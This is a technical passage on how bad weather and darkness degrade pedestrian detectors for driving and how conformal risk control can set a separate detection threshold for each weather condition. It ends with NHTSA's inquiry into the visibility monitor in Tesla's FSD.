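They also ranked the detectors by the share of clear-day mAP50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, that each kept in bad weather. Faster R-CNN came first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. But Faster R-CNN started from a lower score, and its mAP50 for people at night was 31.2%, against 41.8% for YOLO11m. For choosing a night-driving detector, the night scores are more useful than this ranking. DETR came last with 69%, but its mAP50 for people was only 18.7% even on clear days, so the training settings may not have suited it.

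### What fog, darkness and rain do to an image

Fog droplets scatter light. They remove some of the light travelling from a person to the camera and add scattered daylight of their own. The standard description, the Koschmieder model, gives the brightness I of a pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where J is the brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. A person and a wall just behind them are at almost the same distance, so the fog adds the same amount to both, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. With β = 0.02 per metre, a visibility of about 150 metres, t is 0.64 at 22 metres, 0.37 at 50 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres. Distant people are also small in the image. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that this combination explains a result from their tests of networks that label every pixel.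 People, riders and bicycles scored lowest in fog, even though each network had trained on the condition in which they tested it.

Darkness makes the image noisier. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random, typically by √N around an average of N. With a hundredth of the light, the signal falls by a factor of 100 but the noise only by a factor of 10, so the noise is ten times larger relative to the signal. Amplifying the signal amplifies the noise too, and a longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Headlights may light a pedestrian's legs and leave the head and shoulders dark.

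Raindrops on the windscreen blur and distort whatever is behind them, and a wet road reflects lamps and people. Pedestrians put up umbrellas and hoods, which changes their outlines. Snow whitens the ground, and a dark coat may stand out better against it, which could be why YOLO11m's precision was highest in snow.

These changes affect the network through its features. A network turns an image into many channels, each of which responds to some pattern, such as a vertical edge. Many networks then standardise each channel with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ recorded during training:

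z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, and the edge of a leg produces a value of 3. Fog with t = 0.37 reduces this to 1.1. If cracks in the road often produce values near 1.1 on clear days, the later layers will treat the leg as background. Dividing by the channel's standard deviation on foggy images, 0.37, would restore the value to 3. The same rescaling helps much less in the dark, because it amplifies the noise along with the edge.

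### How much of the loss comes from the weather

Mahin and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the change in conditions, but the two datasets also differ in where and how they were recorded. *BDD100K* (2018) reports that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the dataset's videos, from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere. ACDC was recorded with one model of camera in one small country. As the previous section showed, a change of camera and location can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy even in good weather.

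ACDC would have allowed a better comparison, because it also includes images of the same roads in clear daylight. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes on both the clear and the bad-weather images. Its mAP50 for people was 22.1% in clear weather and 22.8% in bad weather. A second detector, FCOS, scored 30.6% and 28.4%. On this evidence, the weather hardly affected the detection of people on foot. For riders, however, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 32.2% in clear weather to 12.2% in bad weather.

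However, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, found that objects in ACDC's clear images are smaller on average and more often belong to difficult classes, which makes those images harder. The study's detector, trained on all of ACDC's conditions, had an average precision of 53.0% in fog and 32.3% in clear weather. Fog surely did not make the objects easier to detect, so a comparison with ACDC's clear images probably understates the effect of weather.

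Artificial weather provides a cleaner test because the street, the people and the camera stay the same. In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) added fog to KITTI images. Reducing the visibility from 150 to 50 metres cut a detector's mAP50 from 50.5% to 21.3%. Increasing artificial rain from 75 to 200 millimetres an hour cut it from 69.0% to 47.1%.

The best evidence on darkness comes from comparing conditions within ACDC, which share a country and a camera. YOLO11m's mAP50 for people was 57.5% in snow and 41.8% at night. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and behind it in snow, which should, if anything, have favoured the night images. In their own tests, both detectors trained on Cityscapes also did worst at night, with an mAP50 of 14.4% over all classes, compared with 19.7% to 29.2% in the other conditions.

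Tests of pixel-labelling networks suggest that unfamiliar surroundings account for part of the night loss. On ACDC's night images, a network trained on Cityscapes scored 25.0%, one trained on ACDC's daytime snow images scored 38.0%, and one trained on the night images scored 59.2%. Training on the snow images therefore closed more than a third of the gap between the Cityscapes and night-trained networks, even though none of the snow images were taken at night. This is probably partly because the snow images came from the same country and camera as the night images.

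Some of these results also rest on very few objects. The reported 91% loss in mAP50 for trucks at night is based on the 22 trucks in ACDC's night images, of which YOLO11m found five. The fog images contained 23 buses, and the average over classes gives them the same weight as 2,134 cars. A good result on the buses helped to hide the lower score for people, and YOLO11m's average score was slightly higher in fog than on clear days.

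The samples of people are larger. If each person counts as an independent trial, the standard error of recall is about 1.7 percentage points at night and 3.2 in fog. Chance therefore does not explain the loss at night, but the losses in fog and snow are too close to rank. Mahin and colleagues also trained each detector only once, with a single random seed, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better. The loss in rain is the least certain figure, because the paper lists 1,661 rain images, more than the 1,000 in ACDC, and does not explain the difference.

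ACDC's labels are also unusually hard for a detector to match, because they include some things that nobody could make out in the bad-weather image alone. The annotators could consult the surrounding video and a clear-weather image of the same place to label these, whereas a detector given only the bad-weather image would have to guess.

### Why good calibration does not reveal missed people

Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a detector's confidence scores match the share of its boxes that are correct. They sorted the boxes into bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

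ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of boxes in bin m, N is the total number of boxes, and the last two terms are the share of correct boxes and the average score in that bin. For YOLO11m the error fell from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, even though the miss rate for people rose from 45% to 64%.

Both results can be true because the calibration error covers only the boxes that the detector produces. Suppose a night street has ten people on it, and the detector produces four boxes, each with a score of 0.75, of which three are correct. The calibration error is zero, but seven people have no box. A low calibration error is therefore no reason to believe that a road without boxes is empty. A high calibration error would still mislead any planning software that treated the scores as probabilities. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 on clear days to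 0.28 in rain.

### Training on real and artificial bad weather

Engineers can leave the detector unchanged and lower its confidence threshold in bad weather, or add other sensors. Otherwise they have to change the model or its input, most simply by training on the missing conditions. This is often easy for night scenes. Sakaridis and colleagues note that about 40% of the images in BDD100K's object-detection set show night scenes, but Mahin and colleagues deliberately left these out. The 35% loss therefore indicates the effect of training without night images, and a detector trained on all of BDD100K would probably do better.

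Labelled images of dense fog or heavy snow are scarcer, but images of one condition can help with another. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on ACDC's clear images plus those of one other condition. In fog, its average precision was 44.6% when the added images showed fog and about 51% when they showed rain or snow. Sakaridis and colleagues found that networks trained on all four conditions together usually did better than those trained on only one.

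If no real foggy images are available, an engineer who knows the distance to every pixel can use the fog equation to add fog to a clear image, and the original labels still apply. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) summarise a 2018 test of this idea in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Training on artificial fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5% to 35.3%, though the test used only 33 real images. The fog was uniform and lit by daylight, so the result may not carry over to patchy fog or fog at night.

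Shapiro and colleagues replayed the same traffic scenes in a driving simulator under different conditions, trained an image generator on the matching pairs, and used it to convert real clear images from ACDC to fog, rain, snow and night. A detector trained on the clear and converted images had an average precision of 33.9% on real bad-weather images. Training with simple edits instead, such as darkening the picture and drawing rain streaks, gave 33.3%, so the simulator and generator added little. Training with real labelled images of bad weather gave 39.1%.

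Image generators can also reduce a detector's accuracy, because they sometimes add or distort objects, so the labels no longer match the picture. When Shapiro and colleagues added the output of one generator to plain simulator images, average precision on ACDC fell from 29.9% to 20.6%.

### Making features from different weather look alike

Unlabelled images of the new condition are cheaper than labelled ones, and *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018) introduced an influential way to use them. The method adds a small classifier that predicts from the network's features whether an image is clear or foggy. The classifier trains to reduce its error, while the main network trains to increase it, so that the features carry less and less information about the weather. Meanwhile, labelled clear images continue to train the main network to detect objects. In total,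 the main network minimises

L_detection − λ·L_weather

where L_weather is the classifier's error and λ sets the balance. One such classifier works on the whole image and another on each candidate box.

Taylor and colleagues list a rise in mAP50 from 18.8% to 27.6% for the method on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog. But on ACDC, which has real weather, Sakaridis and colleagues found that the method lowered mAP50 from 20.8% to 19.8%. The score for people rose from 22.8% to 28.0%, while the scores for trucks, buses, trains and motorcycles fell.

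One possible reason is that Sakaridis and colleagues kept the settings developed for Foggy Cityscapes. Choosing better ones requires some labelled images of the new condition, and the method is meant to work without them. Another possible reason is that the two sets of images differ in content as well as weather. If the foggy images contain fewer trucks, making their features resemble those of the clear images can make the features of some foggy background more like those of trucks.

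A later method, MIC, also trains the detector to make the same predictions when parts of the image are hidden. It did much better, raising mAP50 for people in ACDC's bad weather to 40.0%. Training only on ACDC's 1,600 labelled images gave 28.7%, perhaps because ACDC has far fewer labelled people than Cityscapes.

### Using a larger model to label the new images

Engineers can also run a detector on the unlabelled images and train on its high-scoring boxes as if they were correct. In the usual version, the model that produces these labels is a running average of the detector being trained, so better labels should improve the detector, which should then produce better labels. But a detector that starts with YOLO11m's night recall would leave almost two thirds of the people unlabelled, and further training could teach it to treat them as background.

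Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, use a large model to label training images for a smaller detector, so the car has to run only the detector. The labelling model consists of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on varied images without labels, and a detection stage trained on labelled clear images. It labels the images from new conditions once, before the detector trains on them. They also train the detector to produce features similar to DINOv2's for both clear images and those from new conditions, which needs no labels.

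The large labeller can still miss objects in unfamiliar weather. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, reduced this problem by giving the labeller extra information about fine texture. Their detector scored an mAP50 of 57.6% on Foggy Cityscapes, where the paper lists the 2018 alignment method at 32.0%. On ACDC's real images, it beat Lavoie and colleagues' method by 9.5 points in rain, 6.3 in snow, 4.0 in fog and 1.9 at night. ACDC supplies only 400 training images for each condition, so the method does not need a huge collection, but someone must gather the images before the car drives in that weather.

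### Enhancing the image

Another approach is to clean up the image before detection. Taylor and colleagues describe image-adaptive YOLO, in which a small network chooses the settings of filters that remove haze, correct colours and sharpen edges. The filters and the detector train together, so the filtered image suits the detector even if it looks odd to a person. On real foggy images, mAP rose from 28.8% to 37.1%. A detector trained on the same data without the filters scored 30.8%, so the filters account for about 6 of the 8 points.

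The method can learn from artificial fog, without images of real fog. But a filter that strengthens a faint outline also strengthens the noise around it, which makes the filter less useful in the dark. Shapiro and colleagues add that such methods delay detection and often fail when several kinds of bad weather occur at once.

### Adapting during use

All these remedies require engineers to anticipate the new condition. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network on the road, using the unlabelled images that arrive from the camera. Song and colleagues store the mean μ and spread σ of each feature channel on clear training images. During use, they adjust the network to reduce the total difference between the stored and current values:

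Σ (|μ_use − μ_train| + |σ_use − σ_train|)

This applies the rescaling from the fog example across many layers. Song and colleagues also switch off about 5% of the channels, mainly those that have shifted most, and add small modules that correct the rest.

With a detector trained on Cityscapes, adaptation raised mAP50 on ACDC from 16.5% to 24.5% in fog, from 11.0% to 15.4% in snow, from 7.8% to 13.7% in rain and from 4.8% to 8.9% at night. The relative gains are large, but 8.9% at night is far too low for driving. It is also below the 14.4% that Sakaridis and colleagues reported for the same kind of detector at night without adaptation. The two teams may have used different training settings and test images, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a weak baseline can make adaptation look more useful than it is.

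Adaptation can also make a detector worse. In artificial fog on Cityscapes, adjusting only the standardising layers gave an mAP50 of 8.7%, compared with 11.9% for the unchanged network. Errors can build up over time. Song and colleagues ran several methods through ten rounds of fog, with visibility of 50, 75 and 150 metres in each round. In the lightest fog, an earlier method, ActMAD, fell from 64.7% in the first round to 46.7% in the tenth, below the unadapted network's 50.5%. Their own method fell from 69.9% to 63.5% but stayed well above the unadapted score.

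Adapting to feature statistics is risky because they depend on the scene as well as the weather. An empty motorway has few vertical outlines of people, so a network that adapts there for an hour may amplify other patterns to compensate, and then detect pedestrians poorly in the next town. The adapted network also differs from the one engineers tested. The car could return to the original weights when the weather clears, but it would need a reliable way to detect that change.

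## Setting the detection threshold separately for each weather condition

Engineers can also reduce misses in bad weather without retraining the detector or filtering its images, by changing how confident the detector must be for them to keep a box. In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather on an unmodified YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs. In fog, this cut the average share of objects missed from 25.1% to less than 20%. At night, on another dataset, keeping that share below 20% produced up to 117 false alarms per image.

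### Choosing a threshold from a limit on misses

The thresholds come from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) and which works with any trained model. The engineer first chooses a budget a, the largest acceptable average miss fraction, and collects n labelled calibration images that the detector was not trained on. An image's miss fraction at threshold t is the share of its labelled objects that have no matching box with a score of at least t. Lowering t only adds boxes, so it cannot raise the miss fraction.

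The obvious choice is the highest t at which the average miss fraction on the calibration images, m(t), is at most a. But this threshold only just fits those images, and the next one may be harder. Conformal risk control therefore adds an imaginary image in which the detector misses everything, and chooses the highest t for which

n/(n + 1) · m(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ a

Solving for m(t) gives m(t) ≤ a − (1 − a)/n. With a = 0.2, the observed miss fraction may be at most 0.192 for 99 calibration images and 0.111 for 9. The table shows the left side of the first formula for some invented miss fractions.

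| Threshold | Observed miss fraction | Corrected, 9 images | Corrected, 99 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.307 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.198 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.199 | 0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.154 | 0.069 |

An engineer with 99 images can use a threshold of 0.30, but one with 9 images must lower it to 0.10 and accept the extra false alarms. With three images, the term 1/(n + 1) alone is 0.25, so no threshold qualifies and the system must keep every box. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that any deterministic rule with the same guarantee must also keep every box when there are so few images and none shows a miss.

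Stricter budgets need more images. A budget of 1% requires at least 99, even if the detector misses nothing in them. So if a threshold of the kind Feifel and colleagues looked for gave a perfect result on 99 images, this formula would support a budget of 1%, not zero.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof is short. Suppose someone had labelled the new image as well, and chose the highest threshold t* at which the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images is at most a. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected miss fraction at t* is then their average, which is at most a. The engineer does not know the new image's miss fraction and puts 1 in its place. This makes the condition harder to meet, so the chosen t is no higher than t*, and a lower threshold cannot miss more. Hence

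E[miss fraction of the new image at t] ≤ a

The last step fails for measures, such as precision, that can increase or decrease as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for such measures.

The expectation is over the random draw of both the calibration images and the new image, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies, so the bound does not limit the risk in each image. A detector that finds everyone in four images out of five and nobody in the fifth meets a 20% budget. The bound also does not hold for every calibration set. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% budget for a model that marks growths in images of the gut. The risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, but with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded the budget. Other methods limit the risk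 with high probability for the calibration set drawn. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, point out that these methods keep considerably more boxes when calibration images are scarce.

The budget also applies to the miss fraction averaged over images, which differs from the miss rate over all objects. Hulsman and colleagues give an example in which the detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It has missed 2 of 12 nodules, or 17%, but the average miss fraction is (10% + 50%) / 2 = 30%. In pedestrian detection, an image with one pedestrian therefore counts as much as an image with ten.

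Taylor and colleagues count vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, which matters more for pedestrians. If the detector misses only the person in an image of nine cars and one person, the miss fraction is 10%, well within the budget. Engineers could calibrate on people alone, but the published results do not include such a test, so none of the percentages below is a miss rate for pedestrians.

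### Weather that lasts

Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but images from a drive are not, because fog in one makes fog in the next very likely. Suppose a quarter of the calibration images show fog, and a detector with one threshold for all conditions misses 25% of objects in fog and 18% in every other condition. The average miss rate is 19.75%, within a 20% limit. But a car that enters a fog bank may stay in fog for an hour, and its average miss rate for that hour is 25%.

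In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the average miss fraction under two distributions differs by at most their total variation distance, the measure that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied to test scenarios. If new images come from a distribution at distance d from the calibration images, the expected miss fraction is at most the budget a plus d. For the first section's mix of day and night images, d was 0.4, so a 20% budget becomes a limit of 60%. Clear and foggy images are so easy to tell apart that d is close to 1, which makes the limit useless.

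If the change is a pure covariate shift with a known new mix, engineers can weight the calibration images as in the first section. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds, provided that the imaginary worst-case image is weighted too. For rare conditions, this extra weight makes the limit on misses much stricter. In the earlier example, the single foggy image among 1,000 had a weight of 100. When the car meets fog, the imaginary image also has a weight of 100, against a total of 1,000 for the real ones, so the weighted miss fraction on the real images must be at most 12% to meet a 20% budget. The guarantee still applies only to the average over the new mix, not to fog in particular.

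Farinhas and colleagues instead give recent examples more weight, since these are more likely to resemble the next one. In a simulation whose correct labels changed abruptly twice, the ordinary method had an average miss fraction of 24.6%, above the 20% budget, while the weighted version stayed at 19.6%. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the method's target after each observed error. According to *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026), this works in the long run under any shift. But both methods need correct labels soon after each prediction. Electricity prices are known the next day, but a car that overlooks a pedestrian usually gets no correct label.

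Taylor and colleagues avoid needing labels on the road by calibrating each condition separately beforehand. Aldirawi and Guo prove that each group then has its own exact guarantee, as long as the groups do not overlap. Each group needs enough calibration images, so weather that nobody photographed has no threshold, and splitting fog into day and night, or by density, soon leaves too few images per group. The images within a group must also be exchangeable, so a threshold calibrated in thin fog has no guarantee in dense fog.

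### Misses and false alarms on two datasets

Taylor and colleagues tested the thresholds on BDD100K and on DAWN, a collection of about a thousand real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They randomly split the DAWN images into calibration and test halves 200 times, keeping near-duplicates in the same half. The budget was 20% throughout.

| Test images | Threshold | Average miss fraction | False alarms per image |
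|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each condition | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Calibrated on clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | within 20% | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of the splits, so an unlucky choice of images does not explain its failure. The results for the separate thresholds agree with the theory. For independent images and under mild conditions, Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a lower limit of a − 2/(n + 1), which is about 18% with roughly a hundred calibration images per condition.

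However, the foggy test images came from the same small collection as the foggy calibration images, so random splitting made them exchangeable. The experiment confirms that the method works when this assumption of exchangeability holds, but does not test whether a threshold calibrated on DAWN's fog would stay within the budget in fog filmed elsewhere. The result for the clear-day threshold at night is a better guide to what happens when the assumption fails.

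At night, the detector produces 117 false alarms per image, compared with the 0.1 per image given in the first section as a reasonable working point. At ten images a second, that is more than a thousand false boxes every second, and a planner could not brake for all of them. A tracker could discard boxes that do not persist from one image to the next, but it would also discard some faint boxes around real people. The guarantee would not cover those losses, because it applies only to the detector's output before filtering.

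This drawback may be partly specific to the detector, which never trained on BDD100K. A detector trained on night driving would probably meet the same budget at a higher threshold, so it helps to retrain as well as recalibrate. Retraining changes the scores, though, so the engineers would have to calibrate again afterwards.

### Putting a price on a miss

Conformal risk control holds misses to a chosen level but doesn't control the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, in which the user states the number of false alarms, L, worth accepting to avoid one miss. The total penalty is L times the number of missed objects plus the number of false alarms.

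Suppose a box has probability p of containing a real object. Keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p misses on average, at a cost of L·p. Keeping the box is at least as good if 1 − p ≤ L·p, which is the same as

p ≥ 1/(1 + L)

The cut-off is 0.5 with L = 1 and 0.25 with L = 3, the two thresholds from the street scene in the first section. If the scores there were true probabilities, a carmaker who accepts three false alarms per avoided miss would keep both the box around the child and the one around the litter bin. With L = 10 the cut-off drops to 0.091. Many engineers tune detectors for the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For this detector, that corresponds to an L of only about 1.8, and few people would count a missed pedestrian as less serious than two false alarms.

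A detector's scores are usually not true probabilities, so Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate p from features such as a box's score, size, position and overlap with other boxes. They trained it on 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 labelled BDD100K images, and it works without a weather label. On BDD100K's validation images, its expected calibration error was very low, at 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog, however, it underestimated the probabilities, and 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real. A cut-off at a true 17% corresponds to an L of about 5, so a user willing to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss would in effect get a cut-off that accepts only about five, even though fog calls for caution.

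Taylor and colleagues also found that, for a given L, separate thresholds for each kind of weather were no better than a single one: the total penalty for errors was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of the single threshold. This is consistent with the results on DAWN. Fog hides objects, so keeping misses at 20% requires a much lower threshold in fog. But if a box with a given score is about equally likely to be real in any weather, the score at which it is worth keeping hardly changes. Separate thresholds therefore equalise the miss rate between conditions without improving the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

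L also has one value for every miss, whether the object is a parked car 80 metres away or a child 10 metres ahead. The same derivation would allow a larger L for people close to the car, which would suit braking better.

The paper appeared before the main evaluation of this rule was done. Taylor and colleagues planned to compare its cost with that of a single threshold for values of L from 1 to 100, on 8,090 BDD100K images and 889 DAWN images. They also planned to correct the probabilities separately for each condition. As published, the rule doesn't guarantee a limit on misses. To add that guarantee, they planned to use conformal risk control to find the smallest L that meets the miss budget in each condition, and to use that L whenever the user chooses a lower one.

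### Objects that never get a box

No threshold can recover an object that the detector never boxed. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001, YOLOv8x produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of the objects. In such conditions, the detector can't meet a 10% limit on missed objects, however many false alarms are allowed. A 20% limit is possible, but where 18% of objects are already missed, the threshold can add only 2 percentage points of misses, which may partly explain the many false boxes at night.

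These objects also violate an assumption in the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which is that every image meets the budget when the system keeps every box. An image whose only pedestrian never gets a box still exceeds the budget. The bound can then fail, but only because some calibration sets have no qualifying threshold. Engineers can see when no threshold qualifies, and should treat it as a sign that the detector or the sensors need to change.

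Most other conformal methods for detection do not count objects that the detector misses, because they calibrate something other than the threshold. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, adds a safety margin around each predicted box so that it is likely to contain the whole signal. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) adapts the width of such margins to each box on three driving datasets and also gives a set of possible classes. A planner can use these margins to keep the vehicle away from a pedestrian whose outline is uncertain, but they don't help if the detector predicts no box for the pedestrian.

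In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate the threshold first, then the margins and classes. Taylor and colleagues base their method on the first step, but when checking for misses they count only boxes that match an object. The original checks only whether the system keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects, so three boxes on litter bins could offset three missed people.

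*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls a simpler error, failing to raise any alarm for an image that shows fire or smoke. That is enough for a fire alarm, but a car's detector must also locate the person.

Hulsman and colleagues' study of lung scans is the closest parallel, since it reports how many false alarms came with its guarantee. With a 10% miss budget, their detector found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, at 2.25 false alarms per scan. When they also counted nodules that fewer radiologists had marked, false alarms rose to as many as 118 per scan. So doubtful labels can greatly increase the number of false alarms needed to meet a miss budget, even if the images have not changed.

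### Recognising the weather on the road

Separate thresholds are useful only if the car can tell which one applies. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not single out fog. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) explain in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* that weather services are not a full substitute, because their data are too coarse to show a local fog bank or a road that is still wet after rain. Labelled street images of fog, rain and sand are also scarce, so weather classifiers have to learn largely from other kinds of photograph and are subject to distribution shift themselves.

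Weather is harder to classify in the dark. *ClearVision* (Sivaraman, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues, 2025) classified images from traffic cameras in Iowa as showing rain, snow or neither. A standard model was right 97.2% of the time by day and 63.4% at night, and their best method for night images reached 85.9%. A system can use a clock or a light sensor to determine that it is night, but not whether it is raining.

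Engineers can allow for the classifier's mistakes by grouping the calibration images by its output instead of the true weather. The guarantee then holds for the images labeled clear as a group, including mislabeled foggy ones, though misses in those foggy images may still be far above the budget. A more cautious system would always use the lowest threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps every condition within its budget, but on BDD100K it would cause many false alarms on clear days as well as at night.

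Even a correct weather label leaves much of the image-to-image variation in a detector's accuracy unexplained. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tested a vehicle detector on KITTI drives with artificial fog and checked whether it met a fixed standard of accuracy on each image. With the fog setting held constant, the result changed between consecutive images in 17% of pairs, compared with 11% without fog. In one sequence, the detector found the nearest parked vehicle in one image and missed it in the next two. Taylor and colleagues also tried to predict a threshold for each image from the pixels, the detector's scores or its internal features, but every version failed the tests they had set in advance.

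## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone and can respond to poor visibility only if it recognises the problem in time. Tesla therefore added a degradation monitor, software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough and alerts the driver if they are not. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this monitor may have failed.

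### From one fatal crash to an engineering analysis

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA does not say that the crash prompted the update, though the timing suggests a connection.

On 17 October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of whether FSD reacts appropriately to reduced visibility, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the one in Arizona, that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

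On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents to analyze. The estimated number of vehicles covered had risen to 3,203,754, partly because the inquiry now included newer cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. It usually takes up to 18 months, which would be September 2027.

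NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contained 24 requests to Tesla, with answers due on 12 August. At Tesla's request, the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those for data on each crash and for Tesla's analyses of the alleged defect, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No reply from Tesla appears to have become public by early December. The inquiry was apparently still open on 5 December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese commentary labelled as AI-written.

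### What a degradation monitor must do

The monitor must detect that the camera is impaired. Low sun can saturate part of an image, and fog or dust lowers the contrast of distant objects. But similar signs can appear when the camera's view is clear, since a white lorry also fills an image with bright pixels and an empty snowfield has little contrast even on a clear day. Electrek reports that condensation can form inside the housings of Tesla's cameras and that the software sometimes does not detect it. A monitor that compares each image only with those from the previous few seconds can miss a lens that takes ten minutes to mist over.

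NHTSA limits the inquiry to conditions that the vehicle cannot compensate for. It notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure changes with some bright lights. The inquiry therefore does not focus on darkness alone, which caused the largest performance losses in the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested.

Next, the monitor must determine whether the impairment matters. The same haze may be harmless at 30 km/h and dangerous at 110, because a faster car needs far more distance to stop. A useful monitor would therefore estimate how far ahead the detector can still find a person or a vehicle, and compare that with the car's stopping distance. It could base this estimate partly on lane markings. If the software normally finds them up to 80 metres ahead and now finds them only up to 25, it is probably missing other things beyond 25 metres too.

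Finally, the monitor must warn the driver early enough without giving too many false warnings. As an invented example, suppose visibility is poor in 50 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor gives a warning in 90% of those minutes and in 2% of the others. It gives 45 correct warnings and 199 false ones, so more than four in five are false. To make half of them correct, engineers would have to cut the false-warning rate from 2% to about 0.45% without losing any correct warnings. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false warnings, but it would also miss more of the real cases.

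In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off in two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency requests the number of correct and false detections, the cut-off points and the amount of fog, glare and dust in the training data for each version. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses.

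Drivers also have to notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to respond. Drivers might take alarming warnings more seriously if there were fewer of them, but someone looking out of a side window would be more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a red one with a chime.

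### How early the warning must come

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, on a dry road towards a person standing in its lane. Assume that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert, the value that US highway engineers commonly use for stopping distances, and that the friction coefficient is 0.7. The braking formula from the first section gives a stopping distance of

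30 × 2.5 + 30² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 75 + 66 = 141 metres

At its original speed, the car would cover this distance in 4.7 seconds. The table shows what happens if the alert comes earlier or later than that and the car does not brake on its own.

| Time from alert to impact at constant speed | Distance to the person | Distance left after reacting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | none | Impact at 108 km/h |
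| 3 seconds | 90 m | 15 m | Impact at 95 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 45 m | Impact at 60 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 75 m | Stops 9 m short |

An alert two seconds before impact has no effect, because the car hits before the driver touches the brake. A distracted driver who takes 4 seconds to react needs 186 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 6.2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on reaction times, including the effects of where drivers put their hands and what else they are doing.

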